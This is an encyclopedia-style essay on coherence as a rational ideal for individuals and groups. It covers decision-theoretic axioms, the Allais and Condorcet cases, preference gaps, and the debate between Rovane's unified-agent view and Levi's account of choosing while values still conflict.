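# Coherence as an ideal for people and groups with divided preferences

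## What coherence asks of a person or a group

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is coherent when its attitudes fit together. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person, though many philosophers also count some groups. Someone who believes two things that cannot both be true falls short of coherence, and so does someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Coherence does not rule out foolish beliefs or cruel desires, since these can fit together too. It is still hard to achieve because people and groups often hold conflicting beliefs and preferences.

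Suppose a woman has two job offers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. She prefers the law job when she thinks about security and the clarinet job when she thinks about how she wants to spend her days, and further thought has not settled the matter. Suppose also that a hiring committee of four is split evenly between two finalists, one the better researcher and the other the better teacher. The woman and the committee both have to choose without a ranking of their options.

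One view is that the woman and the committee are in the same condition, because each contains several points of view and has to find some accommodation among them. A point of view here is the set of beliefs, preferences and values from which an agent deliberates and acts. The other view is that the likeness is superficial, because each committee member has her own mind and could leave, whereas the woman is one agent who has not yet decided.

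The comparison between a person and a group goes back to Plato. In Book II of the *Republic*, Socrates proposes looking for justice in a city before looking for it in a person, as a short-sighted reader might first look for the same letters written larger. In Book IV he divides the soul into reason, spirit (the source of anger) and appetite, to match the city's rulers, soldiers and traders. He argues that the same part of a thing cannot act in contrary ways toward the same object at the same time. A thirsty man who refuses to drink is both drawn to the drink and held back from it, so his soul must have at least two parts. Socrates says such inner conflict is "like the struggle of factions in a State", and that the just man "is no longer many, but has become one" (Internet Classics Archive translation).

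Scholars dispute how much the comparison between a city and a person can establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, Socrates sometimes infers what justice must be in a person directly from what it is in a city, and sometimes treats the city only as a hint about where to look. His main argument requires only the hint. Scholars also disagree about whether the parts of the soul are merely conceptual divisions or something like independent agents, each with its own beliefs and desires. The same question arises for modern writers who divide an agent into subagents and model each as having its own beliefs or preferences.

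### The standard requirements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more worth choosing. Being indifferent means judging the two equally desirable. The encyclopedia's example of a traveller choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can illustrate the other terms.

- Credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The traveller's credence that it will rain in Cardiff might be 0.7.
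- Consistency is the requirement that beliefs can all be true together. She should not believe both that her only flight leaves on Monday and that it leaves on Tuesday. For credences, the counterpart is obedience to the laws of probability: if she gives rain 0.7, she should give no rain 0.3.
- Transitivity is the requirement that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she should prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.
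- Completeness is the requirement that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. She should have some verdict on Bangkok against Cardiff, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If Amsterdam is worth 0 to her and Cardiff 1, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is worth 3/4.

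The numbers in the last item come from her preferences. Suppose she is indifferent between that lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. Then Bangkok is also worth 3/4, three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Only relative distances on such a scale have meaning. A friend with the same numbers might love Cardiff while she finds it only the least bad of the three, so the numbers alone can't be used to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

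One more requirement, the independence axiom, concerns lotteries. If an agent prefers A to B, she should also prefer a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to one that yields B with the same probability and C otherwise. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she should prefer "heads Cardiff, tails stay at home" to "heads Bangkok, tails stay at home". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity ranks those lotteries as someone maximising expected utility would. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of a bad outcome is always worth taking for some gain. Orthodox decision theory uses this as its model of a coherent agent.

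Many people break the independence axiom without feeling confused. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with choices like the following, in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

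Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because they would hate to leave with nothing when $2,400 was certain. They also prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, because they will probably win nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth the extra risk. The last column is the same for both options in each choice. Without it, lottery 1 is identical to lottery 3, and lottery 2 to lottery 4, so holding both preferences violates independence. Some philosophers reply that regret is part of the outcome, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a different and worse result than just winning nothing. This reply removes the inconsistency, but with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, nobody would count as incoherent.

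The other requirements do not all have the same standing either. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", so that a rational judge of what is better cannot give it up. Larry Temkin disagrees because he thinks different features may matter in different comparisons. Completeness has weaker support. Many philosophers think rationality governs the judgments a person has but does not require her to have one about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the missing preferences could be filled in without breaking the other rules. Whether completeness holds also depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, the woman prefers whichever contract she signs, and completeness holds trivially. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and in that case she can sign without having ranked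 the jobs.

### Contradictions and circles

An agent's attitudes can clash outright. Contradictory beliefs are the plainest case. Preferences usually clash by forming a circle, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences don't guide her choice among the three, because whichever she picks, she prefers another. In principle, a trader could also charge her for each swap around the circle, a scheme known as a money pump.

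Majority voting can give a group circular preferences even when no member's preferences are circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) works through the standard example, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Voter 1 ranks three options A, B, C, from best to worst. Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. When they vote on each pair, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

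| Vote | In favour of the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | voters 1 and 3 | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | voters 1 and 2 | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | voters 2 and 3 | C wins, 2 to 1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group has no best option even though each voter does. If the group votes on one pair first and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the order of the votes determines the outcome. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. A chair who knew the rankings could choose the outcome by deciding which pair to vote on first. Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

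A single person's preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose she compares three jobs by pay, hours and interest, and from each pair prefers the job that wins on two of the three standards. If the standards rank the jobs as the three voters rank their options, her preferences will form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a related example from George Schumm, in which someone chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes' balls equally attractive in the other two colours.

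The encyclopedia notes that the ornament buyer resembles Condorcet's voters, but each of those voters is coherent, and the circle appears only when their votes are counted. The buyer's own judgments are inconsistent, even among balls of a single colour. She finds the red ball in box 3 exactly as attractive as those in boxes 1 and 2, yet she prefers box 1's red ball to box 2's.

### Gaps, and how to tell them from indifference

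The lawyer-clarinettist has a preference gap, not a circle of preferences. She doesn't prefer either of two options, but she isn't indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes choices of this kind, such as whether to study law or philosophy, in which neither option seems better and the two don't seem equally good.

From the outside, a gap looks like indifference, since in both cases the agent favours neither option. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish the two. Suppose the law firm adds $1,000 to its offer. The woman prefers the improved law job to the original one. If she had been indifferent between the original law job and the orchestra, she should now prefer the law job, just as an extra penny would decide between two identical banknotes. But she still favours neither job, so she was not indifferent.

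van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, trace the test to a remark by Leonard Savage in 1954 and to Joseph Raz, whose example the lawyer and the clarinettist are. They also show that a small worsening can do the same work: if she does not prefer the orchestra even to a slightly poorer law job, she was not indifferent between the original two.

Van Hees and colleagues state exactly what the test assumes. It is valid if and only if, among the three options, preferring the improved job to the original and being indifferent between the original and the orchestra would imply preferring the improved job to the orchestra. This condition is part of transitivity, so the test proves only that the woman's ranking is not both complete and transitive. Someone who wants to deny that her ranking has a gap could say instead that her indifference is not transitive.

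Sometimes that is right. Suppose a coffee drinker dislikes sugar and can taste a difference of twenty grains but not of ten. She prefers a cup with no sugar to a cup with twenty grains, and cannot tell a cup with ten grains from either. If the twenty-grain cup is the original offer, the sugarless cup the improved one and the ten-grain cup the rival, the test would show a gap in her preferences when she simply can't taste the smaller differences. The career case is harder to explain away, because the woman does notice the $1,000, and $5,000 might leave her just as torn. In the laboratory the distinction is harder to draw, since a person told to pick will pick something either way. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, calls separating the two a challenging task.

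The test gives the same result for the hiring committee as for the woman. Suppose the members learn that the researcher has one more publication than they thought. All four think slightly better of her, but the two who prefer the teacher still do, and the vote remains two against two. If the committee had been indifferent between the candidates, the extra publication would have broken the tie. The committee's preferences have a gap even though each of its four members knows what they want, whereas the woman may not have any such definite preferences underlying hers.

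An apparent gap in preferences can also be temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of case: those that more knowledge or reflection would settle in exactly one way, those that it could settle in several ways, and those that nothing would settle. A person asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda may never be able to rank the two.

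The rule a group uses to form its preferences affects which defect they have. If Condorcet's three voters require unanimity, the group prefers one option to another only when all three voters do. They do not all agree on how to rank any pair, so the group has no preference between any two of the three options, whereas majority rule would give it a cycle.

### Attitudes that never meet

An agent can also have conflicting beliefs or preferences without confronting the conflict, because different ones guide her in different situations. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored in separate compartments call this fragmentation. For example, a man may plan his drive to work on the assumption that the bridge is closed, then tell a visitor the same afternoon to come by the bridge. In a company, the purchasing office may plan for rising prices while the sales office plans for falling ones, and neither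 reads the other's forecasts.

In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim describes an experiment in which people's preferences conflicted in a similar way. Students compared job A, with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days of vacation, and job B, with $36,500 and 5 days. Most chose job B. Later they had to name the salary that would make a job with 5 days of vacation exactly as good as job A. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred job A, since job B pays less than that. Psychologists have found such reversals across many kinds of choice, including real bets.

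The experiment is not direct evidence of compartments, because the participants may have had no stored preferences to keep apart. Kim takes it to show that people often construct preferences on the spot for the problem in front of them. Either way, the attitudes behind one decision did not constrain those behind the next. This condition differs from plain contradiction in what happens when someone points it out. The man may say "of course, the bridge" and correct himself at once, but pointing out the lawyer-clarinettist's conflict will not help her, because she already sees both sides of it.

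### Where the positions part

Philosophers disagree about whether the woman can choose rationally between the law and the orchestra while her values still rank them differently, or must first settle how the two compare. Some hold that she has, or ought to have, a single point of view, and that she is conflicted because she has not finished deliberating. Others think of her as a coalition whose parts bargain with each other, and still others as a mind whose compartments have not yet shared what they contain.

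Part of the dispute is over the practical questions of whether a gap in coherence exposes a person to losses she could have avoided, and whether coherence has any value apart from avoiding them. For a committee, another question is whether any fair procedure can turn its members' rankings into one, and whether it should want a common view at all, when it may need only a decision its members can live with. Some of the disagreement is factual, because how much coherence it makes sense to demand depends partly on how much people and groups can manage. Kim argues that no human being could be coherent across every decision they might face, because that would require judgments about possibilities too detailed for anyone to grasp.

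## The view that an agent is a single unified point of view

Kim's point that no one could be coherent across every decision is a weak objection to the view that an agent is a single point of view, because few philosophers who hold that view think anyone achieves full coherence. Their claim is about what a person is trying to do when she deliberates. Suppose the woman with two job offers picks the law firm for its pay and forgets how much she would mind giving up the clarinet. A friend who reminds her is pointing out a mistake in her reasoning. If she had instead overlooked her brother's love of music, she might have been unkind to him, but she would not have reasoned badly about what was best by her own lights. When she deliberates, she is answerable to her own values in a way that she is not to other people's, and this is hard to explain unless her values all belong to one point of view.

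The most demanding version of this view comes from Carol Rovane, in *What is an agent* (2004) and later papers. She holds that to deliberate is to ask what it would be best to do in light of everything one thinks, and she calls the answer an all-things-considered judgment. To reach one, an agent has to resolve conflicts among her attitudes, by dropping contradictory beliefs and by weighing and ranking her values. She also has to identify her options, given what she believes about her abilities and circumstances, and work out what her thoughts jointly imply about which option is best. The woman might believe that she could play in an amateur orchestra at weekends, and also that junior lawyers work most weekends. Taken together, these beliefs rule out an option she was counting on, though neither does so alone.

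Rovane asks only for a commitment to this ideal. People often act without deliberating, and when they do deliberate they usually stop short of an all-things-considered judgment, or reach one and act against it. A man who concludes that he should stop smoking and then lights a cigarette is still committed to his conclusion if he regards the cigarette as a failure. A commitment differs from a tendency to behave in some way because it gives the agent a standard for criticising her own behaviour. It also makes it reasonable for others to ask why she acted as she did and to hold her responsible.

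### How a group could deliberate as one

This description doesn't mention a body or a brain, and Rovane concludes that a group can satisfy it. Her main example is her own philosophy department at Columbia University, which set out to re-examine its PhD requirements. Some members, including Rovane, wanted to require only the dissertation. Others wanted to require one or two foreign languages, serious logic, the history of philosophy, or various examinations.

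The department could have voted on each requirement separately, but majorities made up of different people with different reasons can produce requirements that don't fit together. It could have avoided that by voting on complete programmes, each coherent in itself, but Rovane thinks it would still have had no reason of its own for the programme it chose. If a student asked why she had to learn German, the director of graduate studies could reply only that most of the faculty had voted for the programme, for different reasons.

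Her alternative is for members to pool whatever considerations they think relevant, and for the department to work out what these together support, whatever each member privately thinks of them. On foreign languages, the considerations conflicted. Students should be able to read and discuss philosophy that is not in English. A certificate does little good unless it requires real proficiency, but gaining proficiency takes time away from philosophy. The higher the standard, the fewer languages the department can require, and requiring only one defeats much of the original purpose. If a little German is useless, members also have to ask whether a little logic is useless. Rovane would have set all these questions aside as dictator of the department, but as a participant in its deliberation she had to help think them through.

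Her other example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Groves, the army officer in charge, wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the scientific work, insisted that they meet because they needed to work out together what their results meant. He also told them not to arrive with their minds made up and try to persuade their colleagues. Settling a question of physics by vote would have been absurd. The scientists had to reason from a body of findings and hypotheses that none of them would have started from alone, partly because they did not know one another's results and partly because they disputed some of them.

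Pooling does differ from voting, but the physics case makes it look easier than it is. The scientists had a common aim and could check by experiment whether they were right. Members of a philosophy department can share every consideration, agree about all the facts, and still disagree about whether learning a second language is worth giving up six months of philosophy. If more discussion does not settle the disagreement, they will have to vote or compromise. Rovane offers pooling as a standard for judging whether a group is an agent in its own right, not as a realistic model for large groups or for most politics. Her argument requires only that such a group be possible, though she thinks some real groups may qualify.

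### Agents larger and smaller than a human being

If a department has a point of view, the thoughts that make it up occur in several people's heads. Rovane concludes that when she helps the department reason its way to requirements she would have rejected, that reasoning is literally the department's and not hers. The rest of her mental life forms a point of view somewhat smaller than a whole human being's. She does not think this division is a failing, since each point of view can be perfectly rational within its own boundaries. The one clear exception she finds is Rousseau's general will. Citizens form Rousseau's state solely to protect each citizen's life and liberty, so they all share its aim already and none of them has to divide into separate points of view.

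On this account, an agent's boundaries are set by a project. An agent is just a set of thoughts and actions that share a commitment to reasoning together for the sake of something that requires it. A small child has no such commitment and acts on impulse. Learning to dance or saving up to buy something makes the child check present impulses against a longer plan, and a career or a family can require this across a whole life. But some projects need many people, and others need only part of one person's life. Rovane describes a student who lives in a very traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. She may deliberate from one set of values at home and another at school, so that a parent and a teacher who ask for her reasons are talking to two different agents. The many beliefs these agents share don't make them one agent, since most pairs of people also share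 many beliefs.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) defends the reality of group agents, reject this conclusion. They regard groups as artificial persons and human beings as natural persons, who remain individual agents whatever groups they join. They want people to design groups that do not dominate their members, and expect members to take responsibility for their part in what a group does. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had suggested that someone who belongs to several groups has several identities. List and Pettit called it "little short of comic" to think that such identities could have autonomous voices within one person.

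Rovane replies that their own position leads to this conclusion. They accept that a group can have a voice that does not reduce to the voices of its members. Some of the thinking behind that voice happens in the members' heads, so not everything in a human head can belong to a single human-sized agent. She adds that a member who resigns from a badly behaved group may keep a clean conscience while the group carries on as before.

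List and Pettit could reject the inference from "this is the group's thought" to "this is not the member's thought". A judge who works out what a statute requires, while wishing that the legislature had never passed it, is surely doing the thinking herself, even though her question is about what the law is rather than what she would like it to be. To deny that one episode of thinking can belong to both the judge and the court, Rovane relies on the claim that each thought belongs to whichever point of view it serves, but someone who accepts natural persons will not grant that claim.

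In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Luke Roelofs argues that a whole and its parts can be agents at the same time. Roelofs imagines a future couple, Alfie and Bettie, whose brain implants let each of them correct the other's thoughts and move the other's body. Bettie concludes that they don't need bread, Alfie corrects her, and Alfie's body walks to the bread aisle. By Rovane's standard, the couple looks like one agent with two bodies. Roelofs points out that thoughts within a single brain may still influence one another faster and more reliably than thoughts in different brains do. The two can also draw different conclusions from the same reasons if Alfie values speed and Bettie values certainty.

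Roelofs expects Rovane to answer that we pick out agents to know whom we can address, and that nobody could address Alfie without Bettie hearing. But we also pick out agents to explain behaviour, and an explanation of why the couple hesitated in the shop may well have to mention both of them.

### One body and one life

Christine Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal identity and the unity of agency*, also holds that agents have to unify themselves, but she gives practical reasons for a single person to do so. If the two halves of a brain disagreed about what to do, and each tried to move the limbs its own way, neither would accomplish anything. A person has only one body to act with, so she must resolve the conflict somehow. Korsgaard's other reason is how deliberation seems to the person deliberating. Even if the strongest desire always wins, she cannot simply wait to see which one that is. She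 sees herself as choosing among her desires on a principle that she regards as her own.

Korsgaard's argument also applies to unity over time, because most of what people care about takes time. Nobody can pursue a career or a friendship without identifying with the person who will be carrying it on next year. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual order of explanation. She accepts that there are agents of other sizes, such as states and corporations, and that a different technology might change the basic unit of action, but she thinks that unit is currently the human body.

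Rovane objects that a body can manage with much less unity than this. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient soon moves normally again, and other animals coordinate their limbs without any deliberation. The high-school student can coordinate her body well enough to walk to school and still reason differently when she arrives. Korsgaard's argument is stronger for plans than for bodily movement. The student cannot spend the same summer looking after her grandmother and attending a course in another city, and when she has to choose, values that she had kept apart all bear on one decision. Rovane can accept this, since she thinks shared plans are what give people a reason to unify. The example shows that human lives contain many such reasons, but not that every life must be unified throughout.

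Korsgaard later turned the comparison between a person and a state into a theory of action. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008) she contrasts two models of the soul. On the combat model, which she finds in Hume, reason and passion are independent forces that compete for control. On the constitutional model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different roles, as the offices of a government do. On this model, a movement is a person's action only if it comes from her constitution, and so from her as a whole. The action is good if she chooses it in a way that unifies her.

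*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution* (2009), questions whether having a constitution is the same as being well unified. Korsgaard's example of poor unity is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes out for some air, enters a bookshop, follows a friend to a bar, and leaves with a headache before his beer arrives. The reviewer replies that Jeremy has followed one principle all evening, which is to do whatever he most wants at the time. The reviewer then retells the story with weightier motives, making the book a rare edition that Jeremy wants for his father and the friend someone he hopes to win. A thoughtful person could make the same choices and get the same headache. Unity may therefore be a good quality in an agent, like cleverness or agility, but not part of what makes someone an agent.

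### Wholeheartedness and interpretation

*Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) starts from people's ability to step back from their desires and ask whether they want to be moved by them. A smoker may crave a cigarette but not want to act on the craving. If she sides entirely with quitting, Frankfurt calls her wholehearted, however strong the craving remains, because she opposes it. If she sides with both quitting and smoking, she is ambivalent, and more willpower will not help her until she decides what she wants to use it for.

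This kind of unity does not have to come from weighing reasons. Frankfurt describes a mother who has concluded that the reasons favour giving her child up for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she can't bring herself to do it, even though she has not reconsidered the reasons. Frankfurt would say that her will is clearer than her deliberation was.

Rovane doubts that endorsing a desire can take the place of an all-things-considered judgment. She has sometimes wished to be moved by a desire to attend political rallies, but has never gone to one. Rallies are only one of many worthwhile political activities, and she dislikes crowds. Considering everything, she ought to do something else, so she should criticise the wish to be a rally-goer. A desire about one's desires is one more thing to take into account, and it can be mistaken too.

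Donald Davidson argues for coherence by considering how one person comes to understand another. An observer cannot discover a person's attitudes one at a time, because evidence for any one of them depends on assumptions about the others. A woman carrying an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. The observer therefore has to assume that her attitudes mostly fit together. Davidson thinks that when a man's preferences seem to run in a circle, it becomes unclear what the man prefers. Incoherence can appear only among attitudes that are largely coherent.

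That sets a fairly low minimum. The lawyer-clarinettist is easy to interpret, and the best interpretation is that she is torn. Davidson's argument also leaves open where one agent stops and another begins. He assumed that each agent is one human being, but Rovane points out that a group, or part of a person, could meet the same test if its behaviour made sense as that of one agent.

### The defence of ambivalence

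Many philosophers now doubt that inner conflict is a defect. In *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, Brunning (2015) criticises the ideal of an integrated mind, and he considers Plato's version the most extreme. He also criticises the usual arguments for the ideal, which are that disintegration impairs a person's agency and makes her life go worse. Amélie Rorty argued that ambivalence can be the right response when both sides have a point, and that a person who keeps both in view may find a course of action she would otherwise have missed.

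Patricia Marino compares conflicts that arise from circumstances with conflicts that no change of circumstances could remove. A woman who values her work and her family may not have time for both, but she could manage if the days were longer. A man who values being completely independent and also values depending on his wife could not have both in any world. Defenders of wholeheartedness find something specially wrong with the man. Marino replies that the woman is just as much at risk of wavering, frustration and regret, and no one concludes that she should stop caring about her work or her family.

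Margot Witte's defence concerns tragic choices between people one loves. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a doctor at Auschwitz tells a mother that she may keep only one of her two children. Witte's argument implies that if the mother ranked her children and felt that this resolved the matter, she would be failing to respond to what each of them is to her. She ought to recognise that both children's claims on her still stand, feel those claims as her own, and feel horror at having to choose. Being attuned to the other person is part of what makes a close relationship valuable, and in such a case full attunement requires inner conflict.

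Frankfurt has a good reply. Sophie loves both her children without reservation, so her will is undivided, and the doctor has set her two loves against each other. The case is harder for Rovane, who counts ranking one's values as part of deliberating. She could say that an all-things-considered judgment is about what to do and does not change love or grief. A mother might decide to save the child who is more likely to survive, and not think that she loved the other less. But when there is no such difference between the children, a mother who looks for the best choice by her own values is looking for a ranking that she does not have and may think it wrong to have. If she afterwards calls her choice the best one, she misrepresents what she values.

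*Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* proposes replacing wholeheartedness with humility as an ideal, and treats the self as multiple and precarious. The tragic cases support leaving some conflicts unresolved, but they don't require replacing the ideal. Most people who can't decide about a job or a holiday are not protecting anything by staying undecided.

### Conflict within an agent and disagreement between agents

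Rovane holds that when a human life is lastingly divided between two sets of values, and nothing in it is committed to reconciling them, that life contains two agents. This is partly a matter of definition, since she defines an individual agent as having a unity that excludes multiplicity. Evidence of deep division could therefore never show that an agent is disunified, only that there are more agents. Counting agents this way is worthwhile only if it explains something.

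In the high-school student's case, it explains how she can be reasonable both at home and at school, why a criticism that would trouble her in one place does not trouble her in the other, and why she may feel no conflict until a decision involves both.

The lawyer-clarinettist, by contrast, brings both sets of values to the same decision, and each troubles her while she is thinking about the other. If a lawyer and a musician shared her body as separate agents, each would know what it wanted, and they would disagree like the members of the hiring committee, but neither would be torn. Razinsky (2020), in *Defeated Ambivalence*, likewise holds that an ambivalent person's opposed attitudes are rationally linked even as they conflict, and that she can act in a way that expresses both. Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, lists division and radical ambivalence as separate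 responses to such a conflict, and argues that being true to oneself sometimes requires ambivalence.

Rovane does not have to say that the woman is two agents. While she is still trying to settle the matter, she is one agent with work left to do, which seems right. The difficulty comes if, after a year, she concludes that nothing will ever rank the two jobs, stops trying to rank them, and no longer regards the missing ranking as a failure. She still cares about both careers and thinks about them together, so calling her two agents would only relabel her conflict. Rovane would do better to say that the woman was committed to taking account of everything she values, and has done so. But then she is one agent because she deliberates from all her values at once, and she can do that without ranking the jobs before she chooses.

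## The view that an agent may decide while its values still conflict

A person who deliberates from all her values at once may find that they still rank her options differently when she has to choose. In *Conflict and Social Agency*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1982) argues that she can then choose rationally without settling the conflict. The woman with two job offers can sign with the law firm while still thinking that nothing has shown law to be the better career for her.

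Levi's opponents accept that values conflict but hold that a rational agent must resolve the conflict before she acts, so that she can call her choice the best, all things considered. Levi finds this assumption among decision theorists, who tell agents to maximise a single ranking, and among moral philosophers, who look for a higher principle whenever two principles clash. Some opponents allow that an agent may act before she has finished deliberating, but they treat whatever she does as her resolution. They would take the woman's signature to show that she ranked law first, whereas Levi thinks it may show only that she had to sign something.

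Levi holds this view because he thinks resolving a conflict requires a justification. Someone with no evidence about whether a coin is biased should suspend judgment, and having to bet on it gives her no new evidence. The pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce thought that scientists could suspend judgment but that people facing practical decisions could not. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* places Levi in the same pragmatist tradition, but Levi rejects Peirce's contrast. He argues that scientists have to make decisions too, and that the need to decide does not excuse jumping to a conclusion in either case.

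*Conflict and Social Agency*, a chapter of Levi's book *Hard Choices* (1986), defends the view that groups can be agents. It answers people who might accept that a committee, but not a person, may decide while its values still conflict, on the ground that a committee is not really an agent and need not meet an agent's standards. Economists already treat a family as one consumer with one set of preferences. A group's choice may be nothing more than its members' choices, but a person's choice may likewise be nothing more than events in her brain, and neither fact makes the choice unreal. For Levi, a group is an agent if it has beliefs, values and choices that we can properly criticise by the standards of rational choice. He admits that he has no independent test of when such criticism is proper.

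The economist James Buchanan objected that if a group has values of its own, we can judge its rationality only by those values, not by its members'. Levi replies that a group can aim at its members' welfare, just as a person can aim at other people's. The group then takes on its members' conflicts too. Levi thinks the contradiction in Arrow's theorem comes from requiring the group to resolve all of these conflicts before it chooses.

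### Admissible options

Levi represents an unresolved conflict by giving the agent a set of credence functions and a set of utility functions, where orthodox decision theory gives her one of each. She regards every function in these sets as permissible for calculating expected utilities, and each pairing of a credence function with a utility function ranks her options. In the notation of *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, P is the set of credence functions and U the set of utility functions, and an option is admissible if it maximises expected utility for some p in P and some u in U. A rational agent must choose an admissible option. If there are several, she may narrow them down with a secondary test, such as comparing their worst possible outcomes.

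*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) applies the rule to two leaders who must act together in the Iraq War. George and Tony value the possible outcomes alike, but Tony has become more pessimistic about the chances of success. To deliberate together, each treats the other's credences as permissible alongside his own. The table gives expected utilities on a scale where each man's best option is worth 1 and his worst 0. It uses 0.4 as the middle figure, but Levi's argument works for any middle figure below one half.

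| Option | By George's credences | By Tony's credences |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the course | 1 | 0 |
| Phased withdrawal | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 |

Staying and leaving immediately are both admissible, since each is best by one man's credences, while phased withdrawal is best by neither man's. Levi also counts every weighted average of permissible credence functions as permissible, because an average preserves whatever the two men agree on. Phased withdrawal is still inadmissible, because it scores 0.4 under every average, while at least one other option scores 0.5 or more. If both men had scored it at 0.6, it would have ranked first under an equal average, and all three options would have been admissible.

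If George and Tony tried to end the conflict by assigning a probability to each man's credence function being the right one, they could combine the two functions into a single new one, and they would no longer be suspending judgment. Levi argues that credences are neither true nor false, so there is nothing for such a probability to be about. If the men also disagreed about the value of the outcomes, they would have four combinations to consider, since each man's credences could be paired with either man's utilities.

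Another way to use a set of functions is to require unanimity. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of expected utility theory holds without completeness. According to later theorems, a set of utility functions can represent an agent whose preferences are incomplete but satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. She prefers one lottery to another only when every function in the set agrees. Where the functions disagree, she has a preference gap.

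Unanimity defines her preferences but does not determine what she may choose. Amartya Sen and Peter Walley favour a rule called maximality, which permits an option unless there is a single alternative that every function ranks above it. Maximality permits phased withdrawal, because George ranks it above leaving and Tony ranks it above staying. Levi forbids it because no permissible function ranks it best. He would permit it if either leaving or staying were the only alternative, so his verdict on the three options does not follow from his verdicts on the pairs.

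If two allies want a plan that both find acceptable, that is a further value, and they should include it in the utilities. The compromise may then be admissible, so the rule that forbids it may be less harsh than it seems.

### The Allais choices

Levi also uses his model to defend the common choices in the Allais problem. In his version, someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 1 red, 89 white and 10 blue balls.

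| Option | Red (1) | White (89) | Blue (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
| C | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

As with the numbered tickets, people commonly choose A over B but D over C. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom, requires an agent to ignore any outcome in which both options pay the same. Here the agent must ignore the white column, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

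Levi imagines a Mr Unsurething who knows all the probabilities and prefers more money to less. Unsurething has not settled how much gaining a further $4 million is worth to him compared with gaining the first $1 million. Suppose that $0 has a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, and that he regards both 1.05 and 1.5 as permissible utilities for $5 million. The first million is worth twenty times as much to him as the next four if the utility of $5 million is 1.05, but only twice as much if it is 1.5.

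| Option | Expected utility if $5 million is worth 1.05 | Expected utility if $5 million is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.89 + 0.105 = 0.995 | 0.89 + 0.15 = 1.04 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.105 | 0.15 |

With the lower figure, A beats B and C beats D, and with the higher figure both rankings are reversed. The rankings switch at 1.1, where the first million is worth exactly ten times the next four. Each function obeys the sure-thing principle, but the functions rank the options differently, so both options are admissible in each choice.

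Unsurething can now choose by security. A guarantees him $1 million and B might leave him with nothing, so he takes A. The worst outcome of both C and D is nothing, so he compares the next-worst outcomes, which are $1 million for C and $5 million for D, and takes D. He has made the common choices without preferring A to B or D to C, so he has not violated the sure-thing principle, which constrains preferences.

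Allais kept the assumption that a rational agent ranks his options, and gave up the principle. Savage kept both and considered the common choices a mistake, though he felt drawn to them. Levi keeps the principle and gives up the assumption. He thinks it absurd to insist that Unsurething decide whether the ratio is above or below ten when he has no basis for deciding.

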